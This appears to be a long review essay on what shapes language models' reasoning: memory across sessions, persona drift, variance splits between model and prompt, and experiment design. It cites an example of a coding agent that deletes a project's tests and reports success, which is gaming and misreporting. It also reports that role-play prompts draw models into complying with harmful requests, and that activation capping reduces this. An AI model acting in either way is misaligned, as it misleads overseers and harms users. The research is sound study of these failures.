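To stop models from guessing, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tested a prompt that told them not to answer until the user had given every value needed. The test used maths problems split into pieces. They also trained the same models, first on examples of waiting or asking for missing facts, and then using two copies of each model. One copy received the whole problem in a single message, and the other received it through the conversation. Training brought the second copy's token probabilities for the final answer closer to the first's.

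| Accuracy (%) | In pieces | In pieces, with the rule | In pieces, after training | One message, before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.2 | 29.4 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 | 54.1 | 78.7 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 54.4 | 61.3 | 77.1 | 82.2 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 61.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The rule helped the two largest models and hurt the three smaller ones, much as detailed plans did in earlier experiments. Training helped all five and closed 75–100% of the gap. Because the teacher was the same model as the student, the models must already have had most of the ability but weren't using it in conversation. The simulated users were cooperative, but the trained Llama 3.1 8B did almost as well when users first gave wrong values and corrected them later (69.5% against 71.0%).

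These results count against Liu and colleagues' conclusion that better training alone can't close the gap. They argue that a fragmented conversation leaves out information about what the user means. In this kind of test, though, the user has supplied all the facts by the last message, and models do well when given the same facts in a list.

### Can a system without memory learn from its failures?

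In the position paper *Architectural Wisdom* (June 2026), Chang argues that an agent whose architecture lacks persistent memory between sessions "lives in an artificial present". To improve, the agent would need to know why its earlier reasoning failed. Chang argues that without a record of the failure and the reason for it, the agent can't learn from it, however fluent or capable it is.

Chang gives the example of an unwise agent that is told to clean up a code repository, deletes the tests the project used to detect failures, and reports success. As a remedy, Chang proposes a layer above the model. Before the system acts, this layer must decide how far ahead to consider consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses would be irreversible.

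The example of Tuesday's coding agent supports the basic point about memory. But Chang uses "architectural" to describe the organisation of a whole system, so a text file that a scaffold reads back could supply the missing record. The argument is therefore a good reason to give agents memory, but only weak support for the view that the network itself needs a new design. The paper also reports no experiments.

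On the opposing view, written notes and instructions are enough to give a model continuity. Liu and colleagues provide a partial test. They took a few tasks that a model had failed in conversation but solved from a single message. Another language model compared the two versions and wrote general rules, such as gathering the facts the user gave and ignoring the AI's own speculation. Without changing any weights, they then had a "mediator" model use the rules to rewrite each new conversation as one clear request, which it passed to the assistant.

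They also tried other kinds of memory with the same assistant, GPT-4o-mini.

| What the assistant had | Average accuracy over four tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Conversation in pieces | 53.6 |
| With a summary | 54.7 |
| With Mem0, which stores and retrieves facts | 56.5 |
| With the mediator and its written rules | 73.9 |
| Whole task in one message | 86.9 |

Storing and retrieving facts helped little, probably because the facts were already in the context window. Handa and Azad found something similar with their search tool. Models scored 11.6 points lower when the question came in pieces than when it came all at once, even when the tool had retrieved every necessary passage in both conditions.

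The mediator's 20-point gain shows that a system can improve considerably without any change to the network. The lessons from past failures may not have caused the gain, because rewriting a scattered conversation as one request could help by itself. When Laban and colleagues repeated all the user's facts in a final message, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the same four kinds of task rose from 50.4% to 66.5%. The two experiments differ in some details, but repeating the facts achieved most of the mediator's gain without any record of past failures.

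The researchers also chose which failures to learn from, and they had the correct answers. An agent that writes its own notes first has to notice that something went wrong, and models often miss errors in their own work. If the agent misjudges the cause, its note could carry the mistake into later sessions.

### Drift in the assistant's character

A model's character can change even when its facts stay consistent. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's average internal state when it answered as itself and when it played 275 roles, such as a ghost or a bard. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the network, and a model's position along that direction shows how close it is to its usual assistant character.

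The models then had 100 conversations with simulated users on each of four topics, with up to 15 turns per conversation. They stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Drift therefore doesn't seem to be mainly a gradual loss of character as the conversation gets longer. A practical question might quickly return a model to its usual character, although what a user writes also depends on what came before.

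When a harmful request followed a role-playing prompt, models further from the assistant character complied more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, as the "demon" gave more harmful answers than the "angel" although both were about equally far from the assistant.

Lu and colleagues reduced the problem with activation capping, which prevents the internal state from moving too far:

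new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the internal state, v is the assistant direction (with length 1), h·v is the model's position along that direction, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is 3 and τ is 5, the formula moves the state 2 units back towards the assistant. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. Capping several layers at once cut harmful responses to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall results on four tests of ability. Capping changes neither the weights nor the prompt, so the software that runs the model can be a separate source of a stable character.

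### Ordered, absent and scrambled history

A model might respond to the words in a conversation without following how the conversation developed. Researchers can test this by asking the same question after the history in its proper order, after no history, and after the messages in random order. Suppose a user sets a meeting for three o'clock, moves it to four, and then asks when it is. With no history, the model lacks the information to answer. With a scrambled history, it has both times but may not be able to tell which one the user chose last.

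If a model does better with the scrambled history than with none, the earlier words help even without their order. If it does better still with the ordered history, a coherent order helps too. The test needs questions that depend on order, such as the one about the meeting. The facts about Jay's snowballs would give the same answer in almost any order, so equal scores with the scrambled and ordered versions wouldn't reveal a weakness.

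*Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* (2019) tested how early recurrent and transformer models responded to changes in the conversation history. Both were largely insensitive to them, even when the words within every message were scrambled or reversed. Recurrent models were more sensitive than transformers to the order of the messages. *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) also scrambled the training dialogues, which made little difference to how well the models predicted ordered ones. These models were far weaker than current chatbots, so the results don't carry over directly.

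*Context Curves Behavior*, a January 2026 preprint, compared ordered history, scrambled history and no history in seven commercial models. On medical questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 with scrambled history and 0.62 with none, relative to 1 with ordered history, so scrambled history gave about 39% of the benefit of ordered history. But the score measures only how similar a reply is to the prompt, so a reply that repeats the question can score well even if it is wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly lower with history than without it on philosophy questions, although the preprint's preliminary ratings put the quality of its answers highest. The order of the history evidently changes what these models write, but showing whether it improves their reasoning would require a test with known answers.

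Training may affect how closely a newer model follows a conversation. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) scrambled the turns in training dialogues, and the resulting models tied their replies less closely to earlier turns.

### Which cause can supply which kind of continuity?

A model's architecture determines how much of a conversation it can look up and how accurately. Standard transformers and recurrent models don't carry anything into a new session unless someone saves it. Training affects whether a model uses what it can look up, and gives it a default character. Developers can also carry lessons between sessions by training a model on past failures and releasing the new weights to everyone. This works better for general habits, such as waiting for all the facts, than for details of one user's project.

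A prompt can state a goal or restore a forgotten fact, but only while its text remains in the context window. A system can't bring back a particular event from an earlier session without retraining, a scaffold, or a user who pastes in the old text. A coding agent that made a mistake on Monday needs only one saved line to avoid repeating it, provided that the scaffold loads the line and the model follows it.

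## Can a profile be divided into a model share and a prompt share?

Researchers who run many models with many prompts can calculate what share of the variation in scores is associated with the model and what share with the prompt, even when they can't separate the causes of a single success. These shares depend heavily on which models and prompts the researchers chose, so they are not a general answer to where a reasoning profile comes from.

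### How researchers compute the shares

The usual method splits each score into five parts:

score = mean + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is the difference between a model's average over all prompts and the overall mean, and the prompt effect is the same difference for a prompt's average over all models. The interaction is what a particular model gains or loses with a particular prompt beyond these two effects. Noise is the difference between one run and the average of repeated runs.

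Suppose the overall mean is 3.0, one model averages 3.4 and one prompt averages 3.3. Adding the model effect (+0.4) and the prompt effect (+0.3) to the mean predicts 3.7 for that model with that prompt. If the pair actually averages 3.9, the interaction is +0.2. If a single run of the pair scores 4.0, the remaining +0.1 is noise.

The variance of each part is roughly its average squared size. The model's share is then

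model share = model variance ÷ (model variance + prompt variance + interaction variance + noise variance)

and the other shares have the same denominator, so they add up to 100%. Separating the interaction from the noise takes several runs of each combination. With only one run, an unusually good score could mean that the model suits the prompt or that it got lucky.

### Twelve models and a plastic bottle

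*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for alternative uses for a plastic bottle. It used 10 prompts and ran each model with each prompt 100 times. Software counted the ideas in each response and rated their originality from 1 to 5.

| Share of variance (%) | Originality | Number of ideas |
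|---|---|---|
| Model | 41 | 51 |
| Prompt | 36 | 4 |
| Interaction | 12 | 11 |
| Noise | 11 | 34 |

(The 11% interaction for the number of ideas is what remains after the three published shares.)

Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 14 ideas per response, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged more than 150. None of the prompts asked for a particular number. A request for exactly 20 ideas would probably have brought most of the models close together, so the 4% isn't a limit on how much prompts can affect the number of ideas.

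Several of the prompts did ask for unusual ideas, and those seem to account for most of the 36%. Four of the ten only paraphrased the plain prompt, added a formatting rule, changed the order or introduced typing errors, and they scored about the same as the original. Giving an example or asking for step-by-step thinking didn't help significantly either. Originality rose when the prompt told the model to avoid generic ideas, to think across different fields, or to be "the most creative person on the planet".

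That last prompt also accounts for much of the interaction. The variance between models was three times as large with it as with the plain prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first with the creative persona but as low as 11th with other prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B improved much less than some other models. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with every prompt.

Originality about bottles isn't a sign of mature reasoning, so these percentages are a poor guide to reasoning profiles. The design is more useful than the numbers because every model was tested with every prompt many times. A study of planning or self-checking could use the same design.

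### One more prompt changes everything

Suppose two models take a test of mature reasoning with two neutral prompts. Model A scores 5 both times and model B scores 6 both times. Every score is half a point from the mean of 5.5, and the difference between the models accounts for all of this variation, so the model share is 100%.

Now the researchers add a third prompt, an instruction to answer in the voice of a naive character. Both models follow it and score 2.

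| | Neutral prompt 1 | Neutral prompt 2 | Naive character | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.00 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4.67 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 4.33 |

The model effects are now −0.33 and +0.33, and their squares add up to 0.67 over all six scores. The prompt effects are +1.17, +1.17 and −2.33, and the same calculation gives 16.33. The total for the six scores is 17.33, which leaves 0.33 for the interaction, because B's advantage disappears with the naive character. The shares are therefore about 4% for the model, 94% for the prompt and 2% for the interaction, although neither model has changed.

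The choice of models matters just as much. Adding an old model that scores 1 with all three prompts would bring the shares to about 58%, 28% and 15%. The statistical method matters less. Haase and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which treats the models and prompts as samples from larger groups and would give 4%, 92% and 4% for the table above.

The same objection applies to comparing model and prompt effects in the moral reasoning study by Kasat and colleagues, which included no low-stage character.

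### Do the prompts measure the same thing?

One response is to exclude the naive character on the grounds that it turns the test into a different one. Messing (2026) sets out a rule of this kind in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Prompts count as variants of one another only if they are exchangeable, that is, interchangeable ways of measuring the same thing. They must keep the task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method the same. By this rule, switching from direct answers to a chain of thought is a separate experimental factor, not another wording.

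Messing reports a real case much like the example with the naive character. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall estimate. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth wording, which was reasonable because it mostly measured whether a response fitted within the length limit.

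Excluding the naive character is harder to justify if the aim is to learn whether prompts can change a reasoning profile. The prompt's share will tend to be small if researchers include only paraphrases, but they can make it almost as large as they like if any instruction is allowed. It seems better to measure sensitivity to wording separately, using several paraphrases of each instruction, and to treat the instructions themselves as deliberate treatments, reporting their effects in points on the test.

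Wording alone can still matter a good deal. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed benchmark questions in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or quotation marks. In 99.8% of the cases they checked, the changes kept all the crucial information. They split the variance within each model into two parts:

variance in correctness = variance between questions + average variance within a question

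The second part is zero if a model gets the same questions right however they are worded. For some models, it made up as much as half of the total. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of that half is noise, and they call their figure an upper bound.

Messing's 2.7% and the *Brittlebench* figure of one half are compatible because they measure different things. If a new wording makes a model lose ten questions and gain ten others, its average stays the same. The change would add almost nothing to Messing's share, but all twenty questions would count toward the *Brittlebench* share. The *Brittlebench* kind of share is closer to what matters for a profile, because someone who asks one question gets one answer, not the average.

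### Shares for reasoning and for judging lessons

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning. They ran 10 reasoning strategies, such as chain of thought and tree search, on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Separately, they ran 12 models with one plain prompt. They repeated everything 30 times on six tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets.

Average scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.45 across the strategies and from 0.23 to 0.76 across the models. These ranges can't establish whether the model or the strategy matters more, for the reasons given in the worked example. The data also can't reveal an interaction between model and strategy, because the strategies were compared on only one model and the models with only one strategy. In earlier experiments, detailed plans helped strong models and hurt some weak ones, so a strategy that helps GPT-4.1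 Nano may not help Gemini 3 Flash.

In *ReasonBENCH*, about three-quarters of the variance was associated with the task, the system, the individual question, their combinations and the number of tokens the system used. Differences between whole repeated runs accounted for only about 1%. Individual answers could still have varied between runs, because a model can get different questions right each time and have the same total score. Most of that variation probably falls in the remaining quarter of the variance, which the analysis couldn't explain.

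In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) used a fully crossed design in which 16 models rated transcripts of primary school maths lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several styles of prompt. They then compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned, and divided up the variance in the size of the errors.

The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation, the prompt for 2% and their interaction for 2%. Hardy and Kim conclude that changing the model or the prompt is unlikely to fix the errors reliably. This conclusion is better supported for models than for prompts, because the 95% interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58%.

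The bigger shares involved the lesson transcript. The combination of model, prompt and transcript accounted for 14%, and the combination of model, aspect of teaching and transcript for 19%. Which model did better depended largely on the lesson, so no model had much of an advantage on average. The share for the model on its own can therefore be small even when the models make different errors.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

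Scaffolds raise the same problem as prompts, and some data exist that cross models with scaffolds. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks, using two scaffolds on several of them. On a test of using websites, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. This is a clear interaction, because the better scaffold depends on the model. On another benchmark, a specialised scaffold beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons.

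*Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyses a later version of the same leaderboard, with almost 30,000 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds. The researchers asked how well the results would predict a model's rank with other scaffolds and other tasks. If the number of tasks is very large, the reliability of the ranking approaches

reliability = model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction variance ÷ number of scaffolds)

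where the interaction is between model and scaffold. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5 and four give 0.8, and no number of extra tasks can raise either figure. On the website test, the reliability for models was only 0.148, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised it to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each consisting of one model in one scaffold, had reliabilities of at least 0.935 on all nine benchmarks. The leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which product works best and a poor guide to which model deserves the credit.

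The researchers also compared the variance between models with the variance between scaffolds over all nine benchmarks, and neither was clearly larger. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the scaffold accounted for a tiny share of the variance in their study of AI scientists, but they compared only two scaffolds. The leaderboard's estimates for scaffolds are also rough, because most of its benchmarks had only two scaffolds and many combinations of model and scaffold are missing.

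Messing reanalysed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, for 17 models in six scaffolds. These results covered a larger share of the possible combinations of model and scaffold. Under the leaderboard's published margins of error, 4 of the 16 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks could be told apart. None could be once the margins allowed for the interaction between model and scaffold, which had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

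### A comparison that its author withdrew

A larger prompt share in one model than in another may not mean that prompts control that model more. Soleimani (2025) considered an inference of this kind and withdrew it in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*. Soleimani had two models invent recessions in seven countries so that investors could estimate how much their portfolios might lose. Across 30 prompt templates, the effect size of the prompt was 0.87 with GPT-5.6-luna and 0.40 with Llama-3.1-8B.

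The effect size was partial eta squared, which is

partial η² = prompt variation ÷ (prompt variation + unexplained variation)

Suppose the prompts cause 10 units of variation in both models. With 1.5 units of unexplained variation, the prompts' share of the total is 10 ÷ 11.5, or 0.87. With 15 units, it is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.40. The published figures could therefore come from two models that respond equally to prompts if one is also much more erratic. Llama was far more erratic, as the size of its recessions varied four to seven times as much as the other model's among prompts calling for similar severity.

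Soleimani then compared the models in percentage points. Between the mildest and most severe groups of prompts, the fall in economic growth increased by 4.35 points in GPT's scenarios and by 2.59 in Llama's. The paper describes this as reversing the apparent conclusion, but GPT has the larger prompt effect on both measures. The contrast in points is simply better evidence for it, because it doesn't shrink when a model's answers become noisier. (Partial eta squared also has a different denominator for each factor, so the values for several factors can add up to more than 1.)

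Much of the prompt's influence came from the numerical range that each template suggested for the fall in growth. When Soleimani removed those ranges, GPT's effect size dropped from 0.87 to 0.64. The ten most severe scenarios for one portfolio all came from a single template, about a financial crisis spreading from emerging markets. Soleimani therefore treats the results as properties of this set of prompts, and the shares in the creativity study should be read the same way.

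### Lewontin's objection

In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), Richard Lewontin criticised similar attempts in genetics to divide human traits, particularly intelligence, into a genetic share and an environmental share. He mainly used the norm of reaction, a curve that shows how a trait varies across environments in organisms with the same genes. An analysis of variance covers only the part of each curve within the sampled environments, and gives more weight to common environments than to rare ones. If the curves aren't parallel, a different sample of environments will produce different shares, and neither set of shares can predict the trait in a new environment.

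The two models in the worked example also have norms of reaction. Their lines are parallel across the neutral prompts and meet at the naive-character prompt. Analyzing the first two prompts could not have shown that the lines would meet.

Lewontin also argued that some contributions can't be divided. If one person mixes the mortar for a wall and another lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't measure how much of the wall each person built.

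The philosopher Neven Sesardic replied in *Making Sense of Heritability* (2005) that critics had overstated this problem. A result that holds only for a certain range of environments can still be informative about causes within that range, and critics need to show that strong interactions exist, not just that they might. C. Kenneth Waters's *Causes That Make a Difference* (2007) suggests another defence, that asking which factor accounts for the differences that actually occur in a particular population is a proper causal question, even if the answer would be different in another one.

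Part of Lewontin's objection is weaker for language models. Human genes and environments tend to be correlated because parents provide both, and researchers can't raise the same child twice. But they can run the same model with any prompt as often as they like, so they can measure its norm of reaction directly. With 12 models and 10 prompts, the table of 120 averages contains all the information in the model, prompt and interaction shares, and also shows which prompt helped which model.

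If anything, the division depends on the sample more for AI systems than for children. Children grow up in an actual range of environments, but there is no natural range of prompts for an experiment to represent. Waters's defence would work for a company that sampled the prompts its customers actually send. The company could learn how much of the variation in its product's answers is associated with the customers' wording, but not how a new system prompt would change those answers.

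Several of the cases already described easily meet Sesardic's demand for evidence of strong interactions. The document about introspection helped some models and hurt another, and the opening "Chicken" worked only after a change to the training text. An average effect for either prompt would describe none of these models well. Minor changes of wording in the creativity study had more similar effects across models, so dividing a profile into shares is less misleading there.

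Even a reliable estimate of the model's share wouldn't isolate the effect of its architecture. Haase and colleagues point out that "model" in their analysis combines architecture, training data, post-training, default settings and the company's serving software. A feature that all the models have also adds nothing to the variance between them. If every model in a study is a transformer, attention's share is zero, even though none of them could produce an answer without it.

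## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

To measure what attention contributes to a reasoning profile, researchers would have to replace the attention mechanism and keep the data, prompts and scaffold the same. They would have to test the other causes the same way, changing one at a time and keeping the rest fixed.

### What each explanation predicts

The table below lists five such tests. Each column covers one explanation in its simplest form, and the last row gives a result that would count against that explanation.

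| What changes | If architecture is the main cause | If training is | If the prompt is | If the scaffold is | If the causes interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, same data | Large change in the profile | Small change | Small change | Small change | Change depends on the data, prompt or scaffold |
| Training data, same architecture | Small change | Large change under most prompts | Small change, and prompts keep their effect | Small change | Prompts gain or lose their effect |
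| Prompt, same weights | Small change | Small change | Large change, similar in all models | Small change | Large in some models, small or opposite in others |
| Scaffold removed | Small change | Small change | Small change if the prompt stays | Mature behaviour mostly disappears | Some models lose much more than others |
| Internal feature altered, same prompt | Can't make up for missing capacity | Brings out or suppresses a trained habit | Can't replace a detailed instruction | Small change | Effect depends on the model and prompt |
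| **Result that would count against it** | Different designs trained alike have the same profile | Heavily edited data leave the profile unchanged | One prompt has opposite effects after different training | The bare model has the same profile | Each change is worth the same number of points whatever else is fixed |

Researchers have run all five kinds of test, mostly one at a time. Allen-Zhu swapped architectures and found a gap in reasoning depth on artificial tasks, but the gap didn't appear after training on web text. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, an edit to the training text made "Think duck duck goose" work about as well as "Think step by step". Prompting Gemini 3.1 Pro with different personas moved it across several stages of Kegan's scale. Removing a model's own earlier replies from a conversation raised average scores by less than three points. Llama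 3.3 70B's maths accuracy nearly doubled when He and colleagues steered one of its internal features.

Keeping everything else fixed is hard, especially when the architecture changes. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Olmo 3 7B with a counterpart that has recurrent layers in place of three-quarters of the attention layers. After both had trained on examples of long reasoning, the hybrid scored higher on MMLU (80.5 against 74.9) and lower on AIME 2024 (66.2 against 69.6). But the hybrid also had a slightly different mid-training mix, twice as much long-text training and some extra examples of tool use. Its scores also dropped sharply unless the researchers changed two settings in the software that ran it.

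Even identical data might not make the comparison fair. Merrill and colleagues expect the hybrid to reason better with post-training data adapted to it. If they are right, the existing data favour the architecture they were made for, which would be an interaction between architecture and training.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

If one prompt reliably produces a behaviour, the model is capable of it, but no number of failed prompts can show that it isn't. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since someone with better prompts or a better scaffold may elicit more. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models didn't offer supernatural solutions to problems under standard prompts, but offered them 80–87% of the time when explicitly asked.

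If a share q of all prompts of some kind would work, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all fail is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 3% of such prompts work, the chance that 100 chosen at random all fail is about 5%. A hundred failures are therefore fairly good evidence that no more than about 3% of such prompts work. They are not evidence about other kinds of prompt, such as one with worked examples.

A claim that a model can't do something needs a different kind of support. The theorems about transformers provide it for some problems, because they cover every possible set of weights. Training the model further on a few examples can also help. If this quickly brings out a behaviour that no prompt could, the model probably had most of the ability already. If it doesn't, the case for a real limit is somewhat stronger.

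The same caution applies to architecture, because a network that never learned to check its work may only have had the wrong training. A single network that does check its work is enough to show that its design allows checking.

### Controls for a prompt experiment

A prompt can improve results for reasons other than its content. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested whether French–English vocabulary would help a small model trained on French to answer English questions. Much of the apparent gain of 5 to 9 points on three tests came from a change in the answer format. With the format fixed, the vocabulary added 2.33 points and unrelated statements added 2.60.

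Comparing a prompt with an irrelevant one of about equal length can also strengthen a result. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder not to assume false correlations with a similarly long reminder to answer clearly. Only the reminder about correlations substantially increased the activity of features linked to analysis.

Prompts also tend to combine several ingredients. "You are uncertain about your answer; check your work carefully" expresses doubt and asks for a check. Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi (2026), in *DoubtBench*, separated the two by testing doubt alone, checking alone, both and neither on the same 6,400 tasks. Their main measure is

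effect of doubt = accuracy with doubt and checking − accuracy with checking alone

averaged over a version of each task that asked for visible steps and one that didn't. The effect ranged from −1.43 to +2.59 points across six models, and was positive in three and negative in three. A comparison with a neutral prompt alone could have credited doubt with whatever the request to check achieved.

Each instruction also needs several paraphrases, and some prompts should ask for less mature reasoning, which the Kohlberg study never did. The test should get harder until every model fails, so that scores don't bunch at the top of the scale. Scorers shouldn't know which model or prompt produced an answer, so any mention of the instructions should be edited out first.

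Finally, researchers should measure what a model does as well as what it writes about itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks models questions such as whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer, then compares their replies with what happens. In one example, two models answered no, but the edit changed the answer from 623 to 622. Studies of self-checking should likewise count the errors a model repairs as well as the sentences in which it says it is checking.

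### Asking for the experts' view and the model's own

A contrast design asks about the same thing in two ways and measures the difference. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, a benchmark from July 2026, asked eight models what experts generally think about a claim, and separately what the model's own position was. The benchmark has 104 items and three further phrasings of each, which makes 520 prompts per model. Its most important measure is

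shift = average φ(own position) − average φ(expert opinion)

where φ is the share of sentences that take a position, out of all those that either take a position or report facts and other people's views. A model that is opinionated under both prompts gets a shift of zero, and so does one that is neutral under both. The measure therefore captures how far the prompt changes the model's behaviour, separately from how opinionated the model is by default.

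All eight models shifted, by between 0.09 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.55 (Gemma 3 27B). The benchmark also counts first-person phrases such as "I think", but these were a poor guide to whether an answer took a position. Under a neutral prompt, 27–48% of the relevant sentences in most models' answers stated positions, although the answers contained hardly any first-person phrases.

Liu and Ren included 24 factual questions as a control, since an invitation to give a personal view shouldn't produce an opinion about the rate law of a chemical reaction. But they average these questions with the rest when they calculate the overall shift, and they don't report results by type of question, so a model could raise its score by offering opinions on factual questions.

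Each request also had only one wording. A third prompt partly makes up for this, because it asked for the range of existing opinions without mentioning experts and reduced position-taking about as much. The remaining weaknesses are that each prompt got only one answer and that nobody checked the two AI judges' labels against human ones.

### A design with 72 cells

A fuller experiment would cross two architectures, three training mixes, six prompts and two scaffolds, which gives 72 combinations, or cells. The version below focuses on self-checking.

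| Cause | Versions |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Olmo 3 7B; Olmo Hybrid 7B |
| Training mix | Original worked solutions; the same solutions with the checks cut out; the original solutions with "check your work" and similar phrases replaced by "count the spoons" |
| Prompt | Question alone; irrelevant text; "check your work"; "count the spoons"; a request to sound careful without checking; a request for the first idea, stated with certainty |
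| Scaffold | Software that saves a note after each task and loads it before the next; the same software loading an irrelevant note of equal length |

The mix without checks tests whether models learn to check from examples. The mix with spoons keeps the examples and changes only the words that go with them. The scaffold varies memory because memory can affect self-monitoring directly. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) found that six models recognised their own earlier output almost perfectly when the task made few demands on memory, but after a delay they did better on outside material.

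The main outcome would be

net repair = share of planted errors corrected − share of correct steps wrongly changed

so that a model gains nothing by doubting everything. Multi-step reasoning could use chains of lockers that get longer until the model fails. For uncertainty, the average of (stated confidence − result)² works well, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so lower is better. Consistency could be the share of questions that get the same answer after rewording, counted separately for right and wrong answers.

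The most informative comparison is between training and prompt:

interaction = (spoons − irrelevant text, after the edited mix) − (spoons − irrelevant text, after the original mix)

Suppose "count the spoons" raises net repair from 20% to 45% after training on the edited mix but leaves it at 20% after training on the original mix. The interaction is then 25 points, and the phrase works because of training. If "check your work" still works after the edited mix, that is weaker evidence that the phrase's meaning matters, because the model may have learned the old association during pretraining.

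If the mix without checks lowers net repair under every prompt, the model probably learned the habit from the examples. If it lowers net repair only under the plain question, the model still has the ability and an instruction can bring it out. If the hybrid and the transformer differ by about the same amount after every mix, the architecture has its own effect. If the saved notes help one architecture more than the other, the scaffold may be making up for something that network lacks.

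The 72 cells allow 71 independent comparisons, and three or four would look significant at the 5% level even if nothing had any effect. The researchers should therefore choose the few comparisons that matter before seeing the results. With 500 tasks and five wordings of each prompt, one full set would require 180,000 answers, less than half the number that Ahuja and colleagues collected.

### Why train each network more than once?

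The 72 cells come from only six trained networks, each tested with every combination of six prompts and two scaffolds. Testing more questions would measure those six networks more precisely, but wouldn't show whether training again with the same data and design would produce a similar network.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found this out late in a project on reasoning in Greek. They had compared several training mixes before they retrained one model with only the random seed changed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a bigger spread than any difference between mixes that they had been trying to explain. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, the number of runs needed for each version is about

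n = 2 × (3.24 × σ ÷ Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points needs 11 runs of each version, and one of 3.2 points needs 40. These numbers are rough, since σ itself comes from three runs.

Testing for an interaction between architecture and training mix takes about twice as many runs as comparing two averages, because it involves four. Comparing two prompts takes fewer runs because both are tested on the same network, so if that network happened to turn out badly, much of the effect cancels out in the comparison.

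The spread between runs also depends on the outcome and probably on model size. All three Greek runs kept reasoning in Greek, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three base models with 3 billion weights differed by only half a point on average. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that predictions from different runs become more alike again late in training for larger networks, but not for smaller ones. A pilot with three or four runs would help to set the number of runs needed for each outcome.

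### Open models and the cost

The design needs models with published weights, training data and training code. Olmo 3 is the best candidate because it has a closely matched hybrid. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model took 234,475 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics chip) for pretraining, 4,848 for mid-training, 4,781 for long-text training and 2,409 for training on reasoning examples. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million, based on 1.376 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour.

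These figures give rough costs for the six networks, assuming the hybrid costs the same to train. Merrill and colleagues did find similar training speeds.

| What the researchers train | Runs of each network | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of mid-training | 11 | 32,000 | $64,000 |
| All stages after pretraining | 3 | 217,000 | $433,000 |
| All stages after pretraining | 11 | 795,000 | $1.6 million |
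| Everything from scratch | 3 | 4.4 million | $8.9 million |

The cheapest plan is a sensible start because runs of 10 billion tokens were enough to show the effect of swapping "okay" for "chicken". The costs don't include generating the answers or making mistakes. Experiments and failed runs used 82% of the computing for Olmo 3, though a project that reuses a tested recipe should waste less.

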